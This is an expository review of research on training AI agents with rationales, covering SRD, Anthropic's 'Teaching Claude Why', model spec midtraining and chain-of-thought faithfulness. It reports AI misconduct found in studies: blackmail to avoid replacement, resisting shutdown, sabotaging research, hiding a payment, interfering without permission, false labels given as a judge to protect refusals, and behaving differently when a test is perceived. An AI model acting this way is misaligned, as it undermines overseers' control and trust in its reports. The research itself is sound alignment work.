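Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind early experience, introduce *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (SRD). SRD trains a model to predict, before a task, which mistakes someone is likely to make on it. The teacher is a copy of the same model that has information from the finished attempts.

The agent makes eight attempts at each task. For every failed attempt, the model writes up to three lessons, each consisting of an error, a rule that would have prevented it and a small example. It then merges the lessons from all the failures on that task. This gives two distributions over the same kind of text:

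p_fore = π_θ(· | x, e, c)

p_hind = π_θ̄(· | x, e, f, c)

Here x is the task, e describes the tools and the environment, and c is the instruction to predict mistakes. The hindsight f comes from the finished attempts and can include the correct answer. The teacher's parameters θ̄ are a slowly updated copy of the student's, and this loss doesn't train them directly.

The student writes a prediction z from p_fore. At each position, both versions of the model then give probabilities for the next token after the same preceding words, and the loss adds up the differences:

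L_SRD = E Σₗ D( π_θ̄(· | x, e, f, c, z up to l) ‖ π_θ(· | x, e, c, z up to l) )

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of the two distributions p and q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are identical.

One ALFWorld task was to put two credit cards in an armchair within eight actions. The agent can carry only one object at a time, but the only sign of this is that the "take" commands disappear from the list once it picks something up. Seven of eight attempts failed. Beforehand, the model had predicted a capacity problem but wrongly attributed it to the armchair, which it warned might not hold two cards. The lessons from the failures included the actual rule, to put down one object before taking another.

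Suppose the student is about to name what can hold only one card, and gives "armchair" a probability of 0.8 and "agent" 0.2. The teacher, with the lessons in its prompt, gives "armchair" 0.1 and "agent" 0.9. The divergence at that position is about 0.28, and training reduces it by raising the student's probability for "agent".

Zhang and colleagues add L_SRD, with a weight of 0.01, to a method that already trains the agent's actions, so SRD doesn't isolate the effect of explanations the way ROFT does. The trained agent normally doesn't write out the predictions when it acts.

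### What the predictions add

The table shows average scores, in percentages, for two Qwen3.5 models trained with GRPO. The search column covers questions that require looking things up.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Code | Search | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 46.2 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 67.8 | 77.2 |
| 4B, GRPO and SRD | 56.3 | 45.2 | 56.3 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| 9B, GRPO | 55.1 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
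| 9B, GRPO and SRD | 64.6 | 49.7 | 57.4 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Every average improved, with the largest gains in mathematics. The ALFWorld gains are small, and the 4B model's score fell slightly on one of the six types of household task.

SRD also improved a method in which a teacher, a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution, guides the agent's actions directly. The 9B model's mathematics average rose by 17.2 points, though its WebShop score fell by 3.6. But in those runs Zhang and colleagues also replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with written lessons. When they tested the prediction loss separately, it added 1.7 to 6.7 points on the 2026 AIME problems.

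The most striking result is on tasks that are too hard for GRPO, which learns only from groups whose attempts get different rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% when p is 5%. When a 2B model trained on programming problems, this happened in 98% of groups. The model ended with a success rate of 0.0% on the training problems with GRPO alone, but reached 60.6% with SRD.

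It isn't clear how much of that jump came from better judgement about programming. In one group of failures, six of the eight attempts ran out of tokens before the model had called a tool. Learning to stop deliberating and submit a program could produce a large gain, and a lesson could teach that even if it was wrong about the algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model predict useful knowledge, with successful attempts as the hindsight. Adding this to the predicted mistakes raised the 4B model's ALFWorld score from 71.0% to 75.4% with GRPO, but lowered it from 68.5% to 55.9% with a different base method. Each figure comes from one training run. The main results use only predicted mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues consider safer and less computationally demanding.

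### No expert, and no check on the diagnosis

In early experience, the model must assume that the expert's action was right. ROFT uses no expert, so the model can conclude that its own decision was wrong, that a successful attempt wasted effort, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The explanations also cover states the agent reaches by itself, including those that follow a mistake, which expert demonstrations often leave out.

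The drawback is that nothing outside the model identifies the mistake. An expert action that differs from the agent's marks a step where a better choice may have existed, but a failed test shows only that something went wrong in as many as 100 turns. SRD's prompt adds to the problem by requiring the model to name at least one specific mistake in every failed attempt. If a key is in drawer A 70% of the time, an agent that opens A first, doesn't find it, and runs out of moves made a good choice and was unlucky, but a model that has to name an error would probably blame the choice of drawer.

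Even without an expert, the explanations can draw on outside information. In SRD, the model that diagnoses a failure is given the correct answer in its prompt. ROFT's standard prompt includes a log that names tests the agent may never have seen. Only the version of ROFT without a verdict relies entirely on what the agent did and observed.

Neither paper measures how often the diagnoses are correct. Light and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and warn against treating retrospections as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra judged the steps of the attempts, but not the explanations. Zhang and colleagues report that in 29.9% of 1,889 records, the hindsight included a detail about the interface, such as a tool, an output format or a turn limit, that was missing from the prediction. They counted these records with an automatic word search and say the figure isn't a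 rate of correct advice. In the credit-card example, the lesson about carrying one object came with advice to search all the known furniture, which is impossible in eight actions.

One way to check a diagnosis is to give it to the agent and see whether a second attempt succeeds. Among the methods in Light's comparison, ERL rewards a reflection if the retry works, and SCFT keeps a self-critique only if the revised solution passes. Both scored below ROFT, but they also train on the retried actions, so the comparison doesn't show that checking is useless. A successful retry doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. In Shinn and colleagues' question-answering test, baseline agents that retried without reflections never solved a question they had failed the first time, so the reflections probably helped. But a reflection can help just by steering the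 agent away from its first answer, even if it gives the wrong reason for the failure.

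## Teaching Claude why: reasons for good conduct as training data

Early experience, ACT and LeAct use rationales for why an action succeeds. Developers also want agents to reject some actions that would succeed, such as threatening someone who stands in the way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on explanations of why an action is right. The expert action is to behave well under temptation, and the alternative is something like blackmail. Unlike the rationales early experience aims for, these aren't grounded in observed outcomes, because no environment returns a result showing that blackmail is wrong.

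### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known one. Claude Opus 4, working as an agent with access to a company's emails, read that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. It could either accept being replaced or threaten to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. The researchers had deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

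Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it relied on what it had learned earlier, partly from science fiction, about how AIs behave.

### From 22% to 15% to 3%

The main experiments trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The temptations were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the rate was 22%.

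Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test, and the researchers sampled responses to them. A language model judge filtered out responses in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though they all showed good conduct in situations very similar to the test.

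For the next dataset, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, the directions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to people. The researchers filtered the responses as before, then trained the model on them with the added instruction removed. The misalignment rate fell to about 3%. It fell further, to about 1%, when they increased the training set from about 29 million tokens to 85 million.

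Claude therefore wrote the reasons itself. Anthropic's shorter account describes the responses as rewritten, but the full account describes them as sampled under the added instruction. The reasons appear in the response the user sees because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking. The procedure resembles STaR with hints, except that the hint describes values instead of giving the answer. The filter has the same weakness as STaR's, since a response that declined to blackmail someone for a bad reason would pass.

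The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. The two original datasets also seem to have been about the same size, at roughly 30 million tokens. But much of that text may be the scenarios, and the researchers don't compare the lengths of the responses.

Kutasov and colleagues didn't control for differences in content between the two datasets. The first dataset already included some reasoning. One published response from it discusses the safety of fishing boats at length before rejecting sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". A response from the second dataset, to a different scenario, lists the assistant's duties not to deceive anyone or falsify records, then plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. This response contains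 more ethical reasoning, but it also shows better conduct, because the assistant speaks up as well as refusing. Either difference could explain the improvement from 15% to 3%, so the comparison can't establish the claim in the paper's heading that "the reasons matter more than the actions".

Other changes helped without adding any reasons. When the researchers placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training, the misalignment rate fell further. In separate reinforcement learning runs, adding more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need made its behaviour on the honeypots improve faster.

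### Advice about someone else's dilemma

A model trained on near-copies of a test can pass by learning to recognise the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on near-copies. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a good score no longer indicates much about how the model behaves in other situations.

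Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset of "difficult advice", in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. The 10% limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a number because the people responsible for the grid know more about it and should decide. It suggests letting software take small, reversible measures at once while people approve the larger ones.

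Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of failures. Training on the honeypots had not reduced misalignment on that kind of assessment.

This is stronger evidence than success after training on near-copies, because a conversation about a power grid can't have taught the model to spot an affair in a set of emails. Whatever the model learned had to be general enough to apply to both. But the dataset was developed with the test in mind. The model that generated the dilemmas started from a summary of the failure, which was an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. It then looked for relevant principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how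 Claude should think and behave.

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the advice. Claude first drafted each response with a relevant part of the constitution in its system prompt, and a new instance of Claude then rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The full procedure brought it to about 1%. The dilemmas were the same in both cases, so their subject matter can't explain the difference. But rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. Rewriting only the reasons while keeping the advice fixed would separate the two effects.

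The model's writing in the blackmail test did change. Untrained models that chose blackmail often called it a grey area and cited the high stakes. After training on difficult advice, the model listed five options, rejected blackmail because it meant using private information to coerce someone, and accepted being replaced because the company's leaders had approved it. That acceptance resembles the respect for proper authority in the power-grid advice, applied to the model's own case.

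### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories can describe a character's reasons along with its actions. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. (The 65% comes from a different starting model, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 22%.) The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

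OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. One model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that chose the aligned action and their reasons for avoiding the alternative. Another trained on documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action. Both then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They scored about the same on most chat tests and, on average, on tests of agents. The model trained on the aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the model trained on the misaligned documents did better on another benchmark.

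On the chat tests, both models did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, since OpenAI used no documents about a constitution and left out later safety training.

### The same cheeses for different reasons

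*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on the effects of stated reasons. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. The method trains a model on synthetic documents discussing its spec, after pretraining on general text and before fine-tuning on demonstrations.

The demonstrations were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things or because they favour American ones. Li and colleagues wrote one spec for each reason and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

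The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed a weaker effect, so the reason and the demonstrations both contributed to it.

The content of the stated reason made the difference, because each copy generalised according to the reason it had read. The demonstrations were identical, so better demonstrations, which complicate Anthropic's comparison, can't explain this result. Both copies also had extra text, so its presence alone can't explain why they generalised in different directions. Neither reason was the true one, because no fact about the assistant explained why it liked cream cheese. A mistaken reason would presumably have worked just as well.

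Li and colleagues also tried the method on agents facing replacement. Their spec discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on both the documents and the demonstrations reduced misalignment from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on demonstrations with a chain of thought reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those demonstrations, however, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero even without the documents.

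They then compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. Three specs shared five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

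Stated reasons may also make good behaviour last longer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Li's Qwen3-32B models further on ordinary, unrelated examples. The model without the documents lost as much as 88% of its improvement, while the one with them lost at most 39%. The comparison uses a single run of each model.

### Better behaviour without understanding

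Another small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy shows why we can't conclude from the models' better behavior that they have understood the reasons. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that ended in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts, and it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems also raised it, to 62.5%.

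Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why any of them helped. The sentence about boxing is also closer to a rule than a reason. Still, if a sentence with no relevant content can make behaviour spread this far, wider transfer alone doesn't show that a model has understood an explanation.

Written reasons can strengthen bad conduct as well. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to argue against being shut down. The version whose training text gave the most explicit first-person reasons for staying in operation resisted shutdown most strongly in new scenarios. The comparison text still contained practical arguments for keeping the system running, so the experiment compared more explicit reasons with less explicit ones. The result suggests that an explanation can reinforce a behaviour whether or not the explanation is good.

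The training may instead change the character the model portrays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. On this view, a thoughtful refusal is evidence about what sort of character is speaking. The model could become more like that character in many situations without following the argument in any of them.

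Some of Anthropic's results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about kind, well-adjusted AIs reduced blackmail, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say the stories may work simply by portraying AIs as kind and ethical.

Related work also gives reason to doubt that generalisation follows the wording of a principle. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on others. Similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation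 of 0.45. A separate language model measured the similarity of the descriptions, so the 0.05 correlation may partly reflect a crude measure.

The cheese experiment rules out that any extra text would have the same effect. It doesn't rule out a change of character, since a model could have learned to portray a thrifty or patriotic person. Character and understanding are also compatible, and a character that weighs reasons well might be what developers want.

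Two further tests would help distinguish them. One is a shuffled control that keeps the good actions and the thoughtful tone but swaps the reasons between scenarios. The other changes the facts a reason depends on. The model trained on difficult advice accepted its replacement because the company's leaders had approved it. If an intruder were trying to wipe the system instead, a model that understood the reason should alert the company, while one that had only become more compliant might accept the wipe too.

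### The failures of summer 2026

According to Anthropic's shorter account, its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the original evaluation. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of that evaluation, but later models had not. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give one reason to be cautious about these scores, which is that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

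Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did this secretly, but several interfered without permission and told the team. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. Claude Opus 4.5 objected through proper channels to a misleading safety claim, then helped a hesitant employee raise it with outside researchers after the company's leaders had told the model to stop. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or predict how often they would misbehave in real use.

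The failure most relevant to training on reasons involved Claude models as judges. Each judge read transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would support mass surveillance. The judge then labeled whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, it did so 3.3% of the time. Under the original wording, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases when it had the option to decline. With a stricter definition of following an instruction and no option to decline, correct labels rose to 92.2%.

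Anthropic has applied its new training methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.8 had presumably learned much about why deception is wrong. In some of these cases, it wrote a moral reason for protecting the refusal and then gave a false label. An honest label would have conflicted with preventing surveillance, but the model could have respected both aims by declining to label the transcript. Lynch and colleagues didn't test a version of the model without the new training, so nobody can tell from these cases whether learning the reasons made this failure more or less likely.

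## Do trained agents act on their explanations?

Opus 4.8 wrote moral reasons before some of its false labels, but those reasons may not have caused the labels. Similarly, any agent trained to explain itself before acting may work out what to do as it writes, or it may choose an action from the situation alone and then write a rationale to match.

When Liu and colleagues stopped the ACT model from writing anything, it kept most of its accuracy on 400 pairs of actions. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, compared actions with and without reasoning at successive stages of training and found that agents trained to reason before acting also get better at acting without reasoning.

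### With and without reasoning

They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on GPT-5.4's successful runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL. Each training example had a prompt describing the state, ordinary reasoning before a step, and an action. The reasoning didn't compare the action with an alternative.

At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), the researchers had the model produce two actions from the same prompt. The model reasoned before producing one of them. For the other, the researchers began its response with the tag that opens an action, so it had to act immediately.

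The actions the agents chose with reasoning and those they chose without it became more accurate in parallel, and they agreed more often. If training mainly taught the agents to reason their way to better actions, the reasoned actions should have improved more. The researchers also tested the agents on kinds of task they had held out of training, such as cooling an object before putting it somewhere. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage stayed about the same. When GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in the same situation, it preferred the reasoned one at a steady rate. Its judgments matched human ones in 93 of 100 cases.

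The contribution of reasoning can change during training even if the gap stays flat. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks when it acts directly and 60% when it reasons, and further training raises these figures to 80% and 90%. The gap is still ten points, but it has grown from a fifth of the direct agent's failure rate to half of it.

The study also has no agent trained on the same actions without reasoning. It shows that direct action improves while a model trains on rationales, but the improvement could come entirely from the actions in the training data.

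### Reasoning borrowed from another situation

Liu and colleagues also tested what the model does when its reasoning and its prompt lead to different actions. They replaced the reasoning with a randomly chosen passage that led to a different action, cut the passage off at various points, and had the model choose an action as though it had written the text. Later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. This trend appeared in all three environments, and they report similar trends for reinforcement learning and for a Llama model. The agents relied on the prompt even more in unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because their reasoning there was too poor to change the choice.

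The researchers conclude that training ties the action more closely to the prompt. But as with ACT, the model may instead have become better at rejecting bad reasoning. A random passage can come from a different household task, so an agent holding a tomato may be given a passage about washing a spoon, which it is right to ignore. In ALFWorld, the action that such a passage leads to may not even be on the list of permitted commands. A stricter test would insert reasoning about the same task that recommends a permitted but worse action.

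### What attention can and cannot show

The proposed cause is that an agent's prompt is much longer than its reasoning. A language model uses the earlier tokens to produce each new one, and its attention weights, which add up to one, determine how much it uses each. While the models wrote their actions, nearly 80% of their attention went to the prompt.

Attention also affects what the model learns. Let L_t be the loss on an action token at position t, vᵢ the information available from an earlier token i, and α_ti the attention paid to that token. Then

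∂L_t / ∂vᵢ = α_ti δ_t

where δ_t is the same for every earlier token. Along this path, a token that gets twice the attention also gets twice the training signal. The researchers measured the gradient (the signal that tells training how to adjust the model) and found that the prompt's share was about 73% on ALFWorld, 77% to 79% on ScienceWorld and 83% to 85% on BFCL. They argue that if the prompt already gives away the next action, training mostly strengthens the direct route from prompt to action.

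These shares are totals, so they depend heavily on length. If a 1,600-token prompt gets 80% of the attention and 200 tokens of reasoning get the other 20%, each reasoning token gets 0.1% on average, twice the 0.05% that each prompt token gets. The researchers add that more than half of the positions with the most attention are in the prompt, and take this as evidence of an effect beyond length. But the prompt makes up 89% of the text in this example, so a share of just over half would be lower than expected by chance.

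Attention also doesn't measure influence. A few words, such as "so I should go to the sink", could decide the action while receiving little of the total attention. The gradient figures have a further problem because the model computes its reasoning from the prompt. Some of the gradient that reaches the prompt tokens has passed through the reasoning, so a large share for the prompt doesn't mean that the model ignored its reasoning.

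Tasks with short prompts give better evidence for the role of length. On mathematics, medical and science questions, direct and reasoned answers didn't agree more often as training went on. This fits the explanation, but answering a competition problem without any working is also much harder than choosing the next step in a household task, so the difference could come from difficulty instead of length.

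### Dropping part of the action loss

If the loss on action tokens strengthens the shortcut, reducing it should help. For a random 30% of the training examples, the researchers trained only on the reasoning and the tag that opens the action, not on the action itself. In reinforcement learning, they also ignored the action tokens in 30% of the samples. The table shows scores out of 100 on unfamiliar tasks before and after this change.

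| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning | 55 → 63 | 25 → 27 | 58 → 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training (DPO) | 59 → 65 | 29 → 35 | 62 → 67 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 44 → 52 | 22 → 24 | 61 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 86 → 89 | 40 → 44 | 63 → 69 |

Every score rose with the remedy. In the reinforcement learning runs, scores rose by an average of 4.3 points on unfamiliar tasks and 2.2 on familiar ones, as expected if the shortcut mostly harms generalisation. The advantage of reasoned actions over direct ones also generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though the results for BFCL were mixed. Later checkpoints were no longer more likely than earlier ones to resist borrowed reasoning.

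The share of examples that lose their action loss matters surprisingly little. Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 61 on ALFWorld when 10% of the examples lost it, 63 with 30%, 61 with 50% and 60 with 70%. Removing a tenth of the action supervision produced six of the eight points gained at 30%. If the action loss were steadily building a shortcut, removing more of it should have made more difference. The models went through the same data five times, so removing the action loss may work partly by reducing overfitting. Removing a similar amount of loss from the reasoning instead would test this.

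### Answers that come before the reasoning

Researchers saw signs of this shortcut in question answering long before they looked for it in agents. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

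In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of what the model had written and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered number. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

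How much the model depended on its reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning helped. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did in any other set except algebra. Model size mattered more. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did. On addition problems, models changed their answers less when they were larger or the sums were easier. A model that can already answer a question has less need for its reasoning, and the same may be true of an agent trained for a long time on household tasks.

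If a model has an answer before it reasons, that answer might be detectable in its internal activity. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before it began to reason. For each model, they averaged the activations over the questions it went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference as a direction. They then scored each new question by how closely the model's activations lined up with that direction.

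They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether statements about sports were plausible. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where most of the models also gained a lot from reasoning. On that task, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

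Adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote often reversed its answer. One model then supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have partly changed the answer directly. They also had little success reversing the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

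In their other tests, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. So the models often followed faulty reasoning on these questions, even though they didn't need any reasoning to answer them.

### Where the text does steer the action

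Agents can also follow their reasoning closely, even when the prompt contains all the relevant facts. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, finds its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. On average, the probability it gave to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

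The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In decisions where the text also clearly committed to a move, the preference nearly always settled before that commitment, by a median of 523 tokens. The first half of the reasoning therefore often affected the choice, while the second half mostly came after the choice had settled.

The agent sometimes made a bad move even when the model could state the relevant fact. In three illustrative cases, the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. A larger sample is consistent with this. The researchers asked the model six questions about its situation at successive points in its reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move came with a change in whether any of the model's answers was correct.

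The researchers also define a belief–action gap, which is how much value the agent loses by not taking the best move given what it appears to believe about its position. They decoded the beliefs from the model's activations and inferred the values from its moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the agent's position became harder to decode. Reasoning seemed to bring the moves into line with the model's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. However, the 0.467 figure is hard to trust, because the values inferred from moves made without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new ones, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

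The text experiments are easier to interpret. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its own original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a one-sentence claim that the second-choice move was correct always changed the model's preference when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move. Even when it was at least 95% sure, the claim changed its preference 62.5% of the time.

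*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a similar dependence in Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the training study. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, it was told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. It could work this out from the history, which stayed in the prompt. Without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete files broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command.

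The content of the reasoning mattered. On a fixed set of prompts, the model's own reasoning cut violations from 49% of attempts to 6%, while replacing it with the same number of dots left them at about 47%. A correct table of which files were locked reduced them only to 32%.

The researchers then wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, although the prompt still showed that the file was locked. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. The long prompt therefore had less effect on the decision than its share of attention would suggest.

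But the agent followed the plan in its reasoning more than the facts behind it. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. Okcu's added sentence also contained no reason for the recommended move. An agent can therefore act on its rationale without checking whether the reason supports the recommendation. A rationale that has the wrong price but still ends with "click the blue shirt" may work as well as a correct one.

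These agents hadn't trained on the grid or the file task, whereas Liu's had practised in their environments, either on thousands of steps or through repeated attempts. The file task also requires the agent to combine several events to choose an action, while the next step in a familiar household task is often obvious from the prompt. Reasoning at run time probably matters most when the agent can't yet get the answer directly. Even then, the effect varies by model. With Qwen3.5-9B, swapping the reasoning had a similar effect when the lock had never changed, but little effect when it had.

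Old rationales can also mislead an agent that doesn't reason again before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi kept Qwen3-8B's earlier notes in the prompt, then locked a file that the notes had correctly described as unlocked. When the model acted without reasoning again, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were removed. When it reasoned again first, it was more responsive to the change but still moved the file in 21 cases.

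### Rationales used only in training

Training an agent on rationales and having it write them at run time can therefore help separately. Training changes the agent's weights, which produce its actions whether or not it writes anything first. To measure the two effects, developers could train one copy of an agent with rationales and another without, then test each copy with and without written reasoning before it acts. Comparing the two copies when neither writes reasoning would show the effect of training on rationales, and comparing the rationale-trained copy's results with and without reasoning would show the effect of writing it.

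*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of the first effect. It trained a two-armed robot on recordings of robots and on first-person video filmed by people. A vision-language model learns to describe the next second of movement in words, such as "move forward 5 cm", and sometimes to write a rationale first. A smaller network, the action expert, controls the arms using the larger model's internal processing of the images, instruction and arm positions. The action expert has no access to the rationales or descriptions, and the robot writes no text while it works.

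Google's Gemini models were given the correct movement when they wrote the rationales, so these are rationalizations. One rationale is that kneading requires pressing dough against a bowl, so both hands pull back across it. For robot data, the prompt separated what was visible at the start from the movement to come, so that Gemini wouldn't describe a future grasp as already complete.

During training, Zha and colleagues left the rationale out of a random half of the examples that had one. The loss for these was based on −log p(m | x), where m is the description of the movement and x is the images and instruction. In another quarter, the model read the rationale r before predicting the movement but wasn't trained to write it, so the loss was based on −log p(m | x, r). In the last quarter, it learned to write both, with a loss based on −log p(r, m | x). This mix kept the model from overfitting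 to the rationales and made it practise predicting the movement directly. Liu's remedy, by contrast, always keeps the loss on the reasoning and sometimes drops the loss on the action.

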